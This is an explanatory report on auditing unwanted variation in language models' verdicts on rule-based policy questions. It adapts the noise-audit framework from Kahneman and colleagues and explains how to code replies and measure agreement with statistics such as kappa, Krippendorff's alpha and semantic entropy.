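# Auditing how much language models' answers to fixed policy questions vary

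## Policy questions, unwanted variation and the noise audit

A fixed policy question is one whose correct answer follows from a written rule and the facts in the question. For example, under a fictional shop's returns rule, customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery, but sale items qualify for exchange only. A customer asks, "My sale jacket came 12 days ago. Can I get my money back?" The jacket is within the 30-day limit, but it is a sale item, so the customer can only exchange it and the correct verdict is "no refund".

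A verdict is a code for the substance of an answer, such as "refund", "no refund", "depends" or "declined to answer". Two replies can differ in length or number of apologies and still have the same verdict. But when many customers ask a language model the jacket question, they may get different verdicts, and some of them will act on a wrong one. An audit measures how often verdicts differ and where the differences come from. The design that fits best comes from research on insurance staff, investors and criminal judges.

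### How one question gets several answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it and repeats the step with the longer text. There is no separate step for deciding on the refund, so the verdict depends on the words picked, and an early word can determine the rest. An answer that opens with "Unfortunately" will almost certainly end in a refusal, and one that opens with "Yes" in a promise.

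Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each piece of text. Suppose the model is choosing between those two openings, and at temperature 1 the odds are nine to one in favour of "Unfortunately". One customer in ten then reads a promise of money that the shop does not owe. The model divides its scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, which raises the odds to the power 1/T. The odds become 81 to one at T = 0.5 and three to one at T = 2. At zero the model always takes the most likely piece, so identical input should give identical text, but real systems do not guarantee this. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) re-ran a model's verdicts ten times at temperature zero, and its title indicates that they still varied.

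Chance is only one reason answers differ. This report uses four terms to separate the reasons. A run is one submission of a question to a model, with no memory of earlier submissions. A wording is one of several phrasings that state the same facts and ask for the same thing; "I bought a jacket in the sale, it arrived 12 days ago and I'd like a refund please" is another wording of the shop question. A session is a conversation plus any history, memory or user profile the model can see. A customer who asks about the jacket after ten messages complaining about a late parcel is therefore in a different session from one who asks about it first. A channel is the route used to ask the question and get an answer, such as the website chat, the app, the phone line, or a programming interface that other software calls. Channels can give different answers because the shop bought them from different suppliers,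 gave them different instructions, or forgot to update the rule in one of them.

### Warranted and unwanted variation

Some customers should get different verdicts. For a full-price jacket that came 12 days ago, the answer is "refund". For a full-price jacket that came 40 days ago, it is again "no refund", but for a different reason. A customer may live where the law gives online buyers a right to cancel, regardless of the shop's policy. If the shop dropped the sale exception on 1 June, the date of purchase decides which rule applies. A customer who never mentions the sale has asked a different question, and "depends" is a good answer to it. These differences are warranted variation. Unwanted variation is any difference in verdict that isn't justified by a difference in the rule or the relevant facts.

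Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, a book on scatter in professional judgement, define noise as unwanted variability, so ten film critics with ten opinions are not noisy. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gave Sperling-Magro and Fusaro the contrasting example of two doctors who give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book in the Michigan Law Review, objects that the definition skips the hard question of who decides what counts as unwanted. If some judges are lenient and others average, it is not obvious why the lenient ones should be considered the noisy ones.

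That complaint is fair for criminal sentences, but it mostly doesn't apply to fixed policy questions, because the rule usually determines the right answer. There are exceptions. If a neighbour took in the parcel and handed it over a week later, the day of "delivery" is open to argument, and two different verdicts might both be defensible. An auditor has to settle such cases in writing before collecting any answers, or leave them out.

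Consistency is also different from correctness. Answers are consistent to the extent that they give the same verdict on the same question, and an answer is correct if its verdict matches the rule. If a hundred customers ask about the sale jacket and all hundred answers are "no refund", the assistant is consistent and correct. If all hundred are "refund", it is just as consistent but wrong every time. An assistant that is always correct is also consistent, because each question has only one right verdict.

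Inconsistent answers show that something is wrong. In *Noise*, a blog post on Kahneman's work, Collins says in effect that two inconsistent decisions cannot both be right. If 70 of the hundred customers get one verdict and 30 get another, at most 70 of them have the right answer, and an auditor can know this without having read the returns rule. Inconsistency therefore limits how accurate the answers can be, but even perfectly consistent answers can all be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) documents high consistency with poor accuracy in a task with a known reference. Models ranked genes from the output of a statistical analysis, and their rankings often stayed highly stable from run to run while agreeing poorly with the ranking that the statistics supported. Ranking genes is very different from handling jacket returns, but both tasks have a reference answer that exists independently of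 the model.

### The noise audit

A central idea of the book is that scatter can be measured without knowing the truth. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at a shooting target from the back, where the bull's-eye is hidden but the spread of the shots is still visible. A noise audit applies the idea to an organisation. Several people who do the same job and could stand in for one another each judge the same cases alone, and the auditors compare the results.

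*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), an earlier article in the Harvard Business Review, sets out the procedure. It opens with a customer of a financial firm who sent the same application file to two of its offices by mistake, received two very different quotes, and took the business to a competitor. The audits deliberately gave the same cases to many professionals. Managers in two financial organisations wrote realistic case files. About 70 professionals in one organisation and about 50 in the other each spent around half a day putting a dollar amount on two to four of the files. To keep participants from discussing the cases, the researchers had everyone work on the same day and did not tell them that the study concerned reliability.

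The researchers measured the scatter with a noise index. For every pair of people who had judged the same case, they divided the difference between the two amounts by the average of the two. Assessments of $600 and $1,000, for example, differ by $400 and average $800, which gives an index of 50%. The index averaged 48% over six cases in the first organisation and 60% over four cases in the second, while executives had expected 5% to 10%. It was about the same among people with five or more years in the job, at 46% and 62%.

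The better-known numbers come from the book's account of an audit at an insurance company. Underwriters there quote premiums for unusual risks, such as a bank's losses to fraud, and claims adjusters estimate what a claim will eventually cost. Each file goes to whoever is free, so the choice of employee is effectively random. Executives prepared five representative cases for each group, and each employee judged two or three of them independently, without knowing the purpose. The median difference between two employees judging the same case was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters. A 55% difference means that if one underwriter quotes $9,500, the other quotes about $16,700, and half of all pairs of underwriters were further apart than that.

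Most of the company's executives had guessed 10% or less. Kahneman and colleagues separately asked 828 chief executives and senior executives from various industries, whose median guess was also 10%, so the familiar "expected 10%" rests on two groups. The company's figures are medians, while the 48% and 60% in the article are averages from two organisations that it does not name, so the two sets should not be presented as the same measure. Both sets still show large variation, as does another audit in the book, in which 42 investors at one asset management firm valued the same stock from the same one-page description and differed by a median of 41%.

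Such errors do not cancel out, because the company judges each case once instead of averaging many judgements of it. It loses a client when it prices a policy too high and loses money on the claim when it prices one too low, even if its average premium is correct. Similarly, if the shop wrongly promises one customer a refund and wrongly refuses another, the second error does not correct the first.

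The insurer had not noticed any of this because each client sees one quote, each file has one underwriter, and nobody learns what a colleague would have charged. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman told his interviewer, Nesterak, that noise is a property of a collection of judgements, and that it makes no sense to attribute a single error to noise. A customer who posts a screenshot of a wrong refund promise has shown that the assistant made an error, but not whether the next customer will get the same answer.

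In their 2016 article, Kahneman and colleagues exempt some jobs from the problem of noise. Clerks at a bank or a post office follow strict rules, which guarantee that identical cases get identical treatment. They say the same of algorithms, which return the same output for any given input. By both criteria, noise should be least likely in a machine that answers questions about a returns rule. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* disputes the claim about machines. The review argues that the book, in treating artificial intelligence as noiseless, overlooks the difference between conventional software, which executes rules a programmer wrote, and machine-learning systems, which derive their own from examples. The objection is considerably stronger for language models, because most of them pick their words partly at random. When a model answers in the clerk's place,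 the clerk's rules still exist, but nothing forces the model's text to follow them.

### The error equations

The 2021 book supplies three equations, each a sum of squares. The first concerns a set of judgements about one case whose true value is known. Bias is the average of the errors. Noise is their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average. Mean squared error is what its name suggests: square each error, then average the squares. Then

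mean squared error = bias² + noise²

To prove the equation, write each error as the bias b, which is the average error, plus a remainder n. The remainders then average zero. The squared error is b² + 2bn + n². Averaging removes the middle term and leaves b² plus the average of n², which is the square of the noise. Suppose the right premium is $10,000 and four underwriters quote $10,000, $11,000, $11,000 and $12,000. In thousands of dollars, the errors are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The bias is 1, the square of the noise is 0.5, and the mean squared error is (0 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.5, which equals 1² + 0.5. Because bias and noise enter the equation on equal terms, the authors conclude that reducing noise is worthwhile whatever the bias.

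The second equation splits noise among people who judge several cases:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the spread in people's general leanings, such as some judges being harsher than others across the board. Pattern noise is the spread that remains after subtracting each person's general leaning and the average for each case. The book illustrates both with a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges each set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was 7.0 years. For a typical case, the standard deviation among judges was 3.4 years. The standard deviation of the judges' averages, which is the level noise, was 2.4 years. Subtracting the squares (11.56 − 5.76 = 5.80) and taking the square root gives a pattern noise of about 2.4 years as well.

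One cell of the table illustrates this second half. The average sentence for Case C was 3.7 years, and Judge 3 was on average 2.0 years more lenient than the others, so a model with only level differences predicts 1.7 years. Judge 3 gave 4 years, and the extra 2.3 years are a pattern error, caused by how this judge reacted to this case.

Would Judge 3 do the same next month? The third equation separates reactions that would recur from those that would not:

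pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Stable pattern noise comes from a judge's lasting tendencies, such as always being hard on a certain kind of offender. Occasion noise comes from temporary conditions such as mood, fatigue, the weather or the case that came before. The sentencing study could not separate the two, because each judge saw each case once. Separating them requires asking the same person about the same case again, but an underwriter who recognises a file will usually repeat the earlier figure, out of consistency or to save effort. Researchers have therefore had to find cases that experts would not recognise. At a large American wine competition, the judges tasted some wines twice without knowing it and gave only 18% of them the same score both times.

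The scheme has been fairly easy to apply to other professions. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply it to doctors who outline tumours for radiotherapy. A doctor who always draws larger outlines than colleagues contributes level noise, and one who treats a particular tumour subtype in an unusual way contributes pattern noise.

### The same parts in a language model

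In the shop's version of the scheme, each channel corresponds to a judge and each policy question to a case.

| Part of the error | Among people | In the shop's assistants | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | The whole office underprices fraud risks | Every channel promises refunds on sale items | Comparison with the written rule |
| Level noise | One judge is harsher in general | The phone line answers "refund" more often than the website chat, over all questions | Many questions on several channels |
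| Stable pattern noise | One judge is hard on one kind of offender | The app gets the sale jacket wrong on every run and handles other questions as the other channels do | Repeated runs of the same question on the same channel, set against other channels |
| Occasion noise | The judge is in a bad mood | The website chat gives "no refund" nine times and "refund" the tenth | Identical reruns |

These distinctions matter because each problem needs a different fix. Deleting an instruction to please the customer may fix a channel that generally leans towards "yes". An app that repeatedly fails on one question may have an old copy of the sale rule. Only the last row involves randomness, so a lower temperature is an obvious thing to try only in that case.

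A leaning that looks like level noise can depend on the material. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) had four models sort rules into those that a fixed check can settle and those that need judgement. GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four on regulatory text and the most permissive on an AI agent's operating rules. An auditor who had tested only one of the two rule sets would have reported a general leaning and missed the pattern.

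Differences in wording fit the scheme less easily. In the insurance audit everybody read the same case file, so phrasing was not an issue. A customer's choice of words resembles an occasion in that it is accidental and irrelevant to the rule, but its effect can be as repeatable as a judge's prejudice. If "Can I get my money back?" reliably yields "no refund" and "I'd like to return this" reliably yields "refund", rerunning either wording will show no noise, but customers will still get different answers depending on how they phrase the question.

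*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that compare pairs of answers and each prefer candidate A half the time. One chooses at random on every run, while the other always picks A under half of the prompts and always picks B under the rest. Their averages are identical, so telling them apart requires running the same prompt more than once. In the experiments, lowering the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0 almost eliminated disagreement between reruns, while the variation due to the prompt's wording rose nearly fivefold from a small base. Total variation fell, but someone who looked only at reruns would have overestimated how much more stable the model had become.

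So an audit of a model needs more dimensions than a judge-by-case table. For instance, *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026) divides the variation in models' answers about brands into variance components, the parts due to reruns, paraphrases, choice of model and query language.

### Where the analogy fails

Models are far easier to re-ask than people. Each run starts with no record of earlier ones, so an auditor can submit the jacket question a thousand times in an afternoon without one answer affecting the next. Occasion noise, the hardest part to isolate in an underwriter, is therefore the easiest to measure in a model. This changes if the assistant keeps a memory or a user profile. Once a test account has been used to ask about the sale jacket forty times, those earlier runs can influence the next answer, much as an underwriter can recognise a file. The auditor then has to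 open a new session, or a new account, for every run.

Another advantage is that the shop has a written rule, so its auditor knows the right answer and can measure bias as well as noise without using the most common answer as a stand-in for the truth. Nobody at the insurer could say what the right premium was, and the analysis of the sentencing study had to treat the average sentence for each case as if it were the just one, an assumption that Kahneman and colleagues themselves call wrong in reality. The shop's auditor may still be tempted to use the most common answer because it is already in the data, while finding the right one requires reading the policy carefully.

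Verdicts are also categories, whereas premiums and prison terms are amounts. "Refund" and "no refund" have no midpoint, and a difference of 55% between them has no meaning. With two possible verdicts, the first error equation still works, but it behaves strangely. If "refund" is coded as 1 and "no refund" as 0, and p is the share of runs that wrongly give "refund", then the average error is p, so bias² is p². The variance of a zero-or-one outcome is p(1 − p), which is noise². Bias² and noise² add up to p, the error rate.

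| Share of runs giving "refund" (wrong) | bias² | noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

An assistant that is wrong 30% of the time has the same noise as one that is wrong 70% of the time. Bias and noise no longer move independently, because both depend on p. If the assistant in the fourth row always gave its most frequent verdict, its noise² would fall from 0.21 to zero, but its error rate would rise from 70% to 100%. The book advises reducing noise whatever the bias, provided the procedure doesn't add more error through bias than it removes by reducing noise. That condition is often easy to meet for quoted premiums, but for yes-or-no verdicts on a single question it fails whenever most of the answers are wrong.

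When there are more than two verdicts, auditors can't use even this arithmetic, because "depends" and "declined to answer" have no sensible numerical position between the other verdicts. They instead count how often pairs of answers agree, and may correct for chance agreement with a kappa statistic. Neither the squares nor the counts measure how much harm an error does. A false "refund" loses the shop money or a customer's goodwill, while a false "no refund" on a full-price coat costs the customer the price of the coat, quite possibly without anyone finding out.

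The largest difference between underwriters and a language model is in how errors spread. An insurer's underwriters judge risks separately, so they would all misprice the same risk in the same way only if they shared some training or incentive. A shop can use one model, with one set of instructions, in every channel. If those instructions leave out the exception for sale items, every customer with a sale jacket may get the same wrong promise, with no noise in the answers.

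*A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, a hackathon project by Ng, Reese and Zeneli, found something close to this situation. They had two language models repeatedly predict the outcomes of legal cases and compared the predictions with what human decision-makers had decided. The models varied little or not at all between repetitions, but their accuracy was close to chance. An audit that measured only variation would have rated both models as excellent. Past legal decisions are harder to get right than a returns rule, and we can't tell from a small project on two models how often assistants fail like this.

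## Deciding when two answers are the same

Language models answer in prose, so an auditor has to sort each answer into a category before counting disagreements. The sentencing study hardly needed this step, because everyone reads "seven years" the same way. Replies about refunds are less clear-cut, so a person or program categorizing them will misread some, and a misreading can look exactly like variation in the assistant's answers.

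### A coding scheme for the sale jacket

Here are four possible replies to the customer whose sale jacket came 12 days ago:

- **A:** "Sorry, no. Reduced items are exchange only, and you have 30 days from delivery to swap it."
- **B:** "We can't give money back on sale goods, but you may choose something else within 30 days of its arrival."
- **C:** "You can return the jacket within 30 days for a full refund, even if you bought it in the sale."
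- **D:** "You can return the jacket within 30 days for a full refund, unless you bought it in the sale."

| Field | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | no refund | refund | no refund |
| Conditions stated | sale item | none apart from the deadline | sale item |
| Deadline or amount | 30 days | 30 days, full price | 30 days, full price (not for sale items) |
| Next step | exchange | return the jacket | none for this customer |
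| Refusal or hedge | none | none | none |

A and B have almost no words in common but get the same code in every row. C and D are nearly identical, but this customer would get money under C and not under D. A hurried coder may also misread D by stopping at "full refund". The written coding rules, or codebook, must therefore define the verdict as what the reply implies for the customer described in the question.

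The verdict row gives the audit's main result. The other rows record differences that can still hurt a customer, such as a "no refund" reply that allows 14 days for an exchange instead of 30. Auditors need to decide in advance how to classify hedged answers, because the choice changes the disagreement rate. For example, "Usually not, but it's worth asking in store" could count as "no refund" with a hedge or as "depends". Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) list the definition of the thing to be coded as one of five sources of variation in labels made by language models.

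### Comparing the words

Exact match counts two replies as the same only if their text is identical, so it separates A from B. Searching for key phrases isn't much safer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a stored answer, "Federal Bureau of Investigation", that a model may write as "the FBI" or "F.B.I.", and warns that such rules produce both missed and false matches. A search for "full refund", for example, would count C and D as the same.

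Word-overlap scores give partial credit. A common one, F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. A and B share only "you", "30" and "days", so they score 2 × 3/37, or 16%. C and D share 18 words and score 2 × 18/39, or 92%. The score ranks the two pairs in the wrong order. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports a score of 0% for "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which it treats as identical in meaning, though whether they match depends on the question.

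Another approach converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) used it to compare four models' answers to 44 questions about a published simulation. They treat the score as a coarse sign that two texts cover the same topic, and note that a low score does not necessarily mean the texts disagree. Texts such as C and D can also score high without agreeing, because they cover the same topic.

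*Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation, Robust Noise Reduction* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind of error in customer service. A cloud-computing customer asked about auditing a single index. The human expert replied by asking what the customer meant, while the model told the customer to audit the whole cluster. A small scoring model accepted the replies as consistent because both mentioned auditing a single index, but a larger model acting as judge rejected the match.

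Similarity scores also need a cut-off, and the result depends on it. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, had a person sort model answers by meaning and compared several automatic methods with the result. On questions whose answers had more than one meaning, embedding clusters agreed with the person on 82% of pairs of answers at a distance cut-off of 0.05, but on only 66% at 0.15. Methods based on entailment agreed on 84% to 85%.

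### Two-way entailment and semantic entropy

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris." A language model checks entailment in both directions. The first answer starts a cluster, and each later answer joins an existing cluster if it is equivalent to that cluster's first member. Otherwise it starts a new one.

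Entailment can also be scored by degree. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) multiplies the estimated probabilities of entailment in each direction and takes the square root of the product. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.3, so a high probability in one direction doesn't make up for a low one in the other.

For an audit, two-way entailment is often too strict. "No, it's exchange only, and you have 18 days left" entails "No, it's exchange only", but the shorter reply doesn't entail the longer one. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) shows that the test can fail when replies add harmless detail or reorder information. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar failure, in which their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers for the launch date of a television service.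 An auditor can avoid most of these failures by asking the checker only whether both replies give this customer the same entitlement.

Semantic entropy measures how widely answers spread over the clusters. If p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

This is the discrete version, which needs only the answers. The standard version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to each text, which an outside auditor often cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform similarly.

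Suppose ten runs of the jacket question give seven "no refund", two "refund" and one "depends". The three terms, 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, add up to an entropy of 0.80. Ten matching verdicts would give zero. If no two replies matched word for word, counting each different text as a different answer would give ln 10, or 2.30. Suppose also that four of the seven "no refund" replies mention the 18 remaining days, and a strict entailment check puts those four in a separate cluster. The shares become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy rises to 1.28 although no verdict has changed.

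Like any measure of consistency, semantic entropy doesn't show which verdict is right, and Farquhar acknowledged in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. It does help find wrong answers when a model is guessing. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed on the text itself. But the researchers withheld the source passages to make errors more common, so the result may not hold for an assistant that can read the returns rule.

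Ten runs can also miss a rare verdict. A verdict with a 5% chance of appearing in each run will be absent from all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). McCabe and colleagues found that the discrete calculation underestimates entropy at such sample sizes. Their correction draws on methods ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

### Models and people as coders

A language model used as a judge can read the question, the codebook and the reply, and return a code. This suits the shop better than a general test of meaning, because the codebook can settle cases such as D. Ma and colleagues found that a judge of this kind was 91.5% accurate against 152 human annotations. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), judges scored how well the answers in each of 100 lists agreed in meaning. Their scores correlated with those of two experts at 0.80 and fell within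 one point of them 91% of the time, but matched exactly only 66% of the time. The exact-match rate is the relevant one for verdicts, because "refund" and "no refund" are separate categories rather than points on a scale.

Judges that agree may still share errors. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) found close agreement among four judges, but all four came from OpenAI or Google. Where agreement was low, the usual causes were leniency and superficial keyword matching. Keyword matching is the kind of error that would confuse C with D. A judge's code can also contradict its written explanation. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently returned scores inconsistent with its written reasoning in preliminary tests on one benchmark. The software that extracts the code can fail too, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists extraction failures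 and fallback rules among the things to check.

Judges also vary from run to run. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a judge at temperature zero compared two models' replies to 50 prompts, ten times each. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 prompts, but the average flip rate on the other ten was 32.2%, which made it 6.4% across all 50. The same model still won overall in every run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took 11 votes on average to recover the majority verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. Picking the better of two replies is harder than checking whether one promises a refund, so the shop's judge will probably flip less, and mostly on hedged replies. But even a little judge noise can matter when comparing models with close scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the uncertainty from rerunning the judge was about as large as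 typical gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

Human coders are slower and more expensive than automatic ones, and they show level, pattern and occasion noise, as other professionals do. They are still needed to check an automatic coder's work, because a second automatic coder may fail on the same replies.

### When the coder creates the variation

Suppose an assistant gives the same verdict every time, there are only two codes, and the coder picks the wrong one with probability e, independently for each reply. Two replies appear to disagree when the coder misreads exactly one of them, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If the coder is 91.5% accurate, e is 8.5%, and about 16% of pairs would appear to disagree even though the assistant never varied.

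Errors that depend on the source are worse, because more data will not average them out. If a coder handles phone transcripts badly and chat messages well, the audit will find a difference between channels that may not exist. Żatuchin's brand study shows how hard it can be to rule this out. It collected 12,933 answers about 20 Central and Eastern European brands, in eight languages and from three models. An automatic classifier scored each answer's sentiment towards the brand from −1 to 1. In the paper's first version, the query's language accounted for 26.5% of the variance of a single answer and the brand for 1.5%. Żatuchin called language the largest systematic source of variation and advised spreading queries across languages.

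That version warned that the classifier was noisy on long answers, but treated the comparison between sources as sound. The comparison is sound only if the classifier behaves the same way in every language, and the revision of November 2026 gives reasons to doubt that it does. The classifier was trained on tweets, and English was the only one of the study's languages in its training examples. It also cut off long texts and could not be set to score a particular brand. It gave negative scores to 591 of 1,620 English answers (36%) and to 77 of the 11,313 answers in the other seven languages (0.7%).

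When Żatuchin left English out, the language share fell from 26.49% to 5.07%. The total variance also fell, by 65.08%, so the variance due to language shrank to about one-fifteenth of its original size. Removing the language that stands out most will shrink the language share whatever the cause, so the drop doesn't prove that the classifier was at fault. The models may really be more critical in English. The revision leaves both explanations open and proposes that people recode a blinded sample balanced across languages, which Żatuchin has not yet done.

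### Checking the coder

The shop's auditor can do the equivalent check in a few days:

1. **Fix the codebook.** Try it on a few dozen replies, add rulings for the hard ones, and make no further changes once the main coding starts.
2. **Sample every channel and every code.** Fifty replies per channel is a reasonable start, but even if the coder gets all 50 right, its error rate there could still be as high as 6%. If the sample contains extra replies with rare codes, weight the results to match the full set.
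3. **Hide the source.** Remove the channel, model, date and automatic code, then shuffle the replies. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, people rated codes that the judge had already given, which is a weaker test than coding from scratch. Nobody can hide the language of a reply, but the auditor can add translated copies and see whether their codes change.
4. **Have two people code alone.** Record how often they differ, with a kappa statistic if chance agreement is likely, before they discuss anything. The experts in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* settled their differences by discussion, which gives a clean standard but hides how hard the task was.
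5. **Compare the automatic codes with the agreed human codes, channel by channel.** Rerun the automatic coder on the same replies as well. A second one from another company would show how much depends on the choice of coder, which an auditor can later treat as a variance component.
6. **Keep refusals and unreadable replies in the data.** Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put questions about preferences to eight models in five formats. One format produced 92.3% usable answers and another 71.9%, and three models had too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis. Dropping such replies could make an assistant that often declines look more consistent than it is.

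The report should give the coder's error rate next to the disagreement rate. Suppose 12% of pairs disagree and the coder misreads 2% of replies. If there are two codes and the errors are independent, a matching pair looks different when the coder misreads exactly one of its replies, which has probability q = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 3.9%. A differing pair looks the same with the same probability, so if d is the true disagreement rate, the observed rate is d(1 − q) + (1 − d)q. Setting this equal to 12% gives a d of about 9%. The auditor should publish the observed rate, the coder's error rate and the corrected rate, and label the last as an estimate, since it is wrong if the coder's errors cluster in one channel.

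## Measuring agreement between answers

Once the auditor has coded the replies, the verdicts form a table with one row per question and one column per run, session or channel. Several statistics can summarise this table, and the same answers can score 0.29 on one and 0.91 on another.

### Reruns of a single question

Ten runs of the jacket question gave seven "no refund", two "refund" and one "depends". Raw agreement is the share of answer pairs that have the same verdict. Ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 21 match on "no refund" and one matches on "refund", so raw agreement is 22/45, or 0.49. Two customers who ask this question have roughly an even chance of getting the same verdict.

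The share of the most common verdict is 7/10, or 0.70. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure across wordings, dividing the count of the most frequent answer by the number of valid wordings. The flip rate is the remainder, 0.30. Neither number depends on how the other three answers split. If all three had been "refund", raw agreement would rise to 0.53 and entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.61, but the flip rate would stay at 0.30. Entropy also depends on the base of the logarithm. With base 2, as in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the 0.80 becomes 1.16 bits.

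The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. It can understate how often a rerun would change the verdict, because the earlier run may itself have been in the minority. On a question with two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 14%, two runs differ with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* takes flip rates of about 14% to mean that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun, which is too low.

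The share of the most common verdict also tends to be higher when there are few runs. If an assistant picks between two verdicts by coin toss, three runs always give a share of at least 2/3, and the average is 0.75. Raw agreement for the same assistant averages 0.50 however many runs the auditor makes, so it is safer for comparing questions with different numbers of runs.

### Correcting for chance

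Two sessions can match often simply because one verdict is very common. Chance-corrected statistics try to allow for this, and most of them have the same form:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the observed agreement equals the expected agreement. The statistics differ in how they calculate expected agreement. In the table, pₖ is the share of all answers with verdict k, and K is the number of codes in the codebook.

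| Statistic | Expected agreement | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | For each verdict, multiply its share in one session by its share in the other, then add up | Two sessions or channels |
| Fleiss' kappa | Σ pₖ² | Two or more columns with no gaps |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for Fleiss' kappa, with a small-sample adjustment | Two or more columns, gaps allowed; also amounts |
| Gwet's AC1 | Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (K − 1) | Two or more columns |

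Suppose the website chat, the app and the phone line each answer the same four questions. All three agree on two of the questions, and on each of the other two, one channel differs. Raw agreement is 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/3, which averages 0.67. If half of the twelve answers are "refund" and half "no refund", expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.67 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.33.

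*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn from the pool without replacement differ. With twelve answers, it is 0.5 × 12/11 rather than 0.5, which makes alpha 0.39. The gap between alpha and Fleiss' kappa shrinks quickly as the number of answers grows.

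Krippendorff's alpha is more useful than Fleiss' kappa when answers are missing. If a dropped phone call loses one answer, an auditor using kappa has to discard the whole question, while one using alpha loses only that answer. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, deleted half of the ratings in three simulated data sets. Alpha stayed within 1% of the true value on average, and Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20%. But they deleted ratings at random, and an assistant does not decline questions at random, so auditors should not treat refusals as missing answers.

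Chance-corrected statistics in the kappa family cannot measure how stable the answers to a single question are. With only one question, the expected agreement is calculated from the same answers as the observed agreement. Fleiss' kappa is therefore −0.11 for the jacket runs and for any other ten runs of one question, unless all ten answers match, in which case the formula divides zero by zero. These statistics need a set of questions with different verdicts, and the mix of verdicts strongly affects their values.

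### Fifty questions in two sessions

Suppose an auditor asks the same 50 yes/no questions in two sessions, each about whether some customer can get a refund.

In Case A, both sessions answer "yes" to 45 questions and "no" to one. In Case B, both answer "yes" to 23 and "no" to 23. In each case, the sessions disagree on four questions, with each session answering "yes" to two of them.

| Statistic | Case A | Case B |
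|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on "yes" | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on "no" | 0.33 | 0.92 |

In Case A, each session answers "yes" 94% of the time. Two unrelated sessions answering "yes" at that rate would agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%, of questions by chance. The observed agreement of 92% is 3.3 points above that level, out of a possible 11.3, so kappa is 0.0328/0.1128 = 0.29. In Case B, the expected agreement is 50%, and the observed agreement is 42 points above that, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.84.

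The last two rows of the table show the same thing in more practical terms. Case A has six "no" answers, three per session, and only two are matched by a "no" in the other session. If one session refuses a customer, the other session would therefore say "yes" two times out of three. Raw agreement hides this because the 45 easy matches outweigh the few disagreements.

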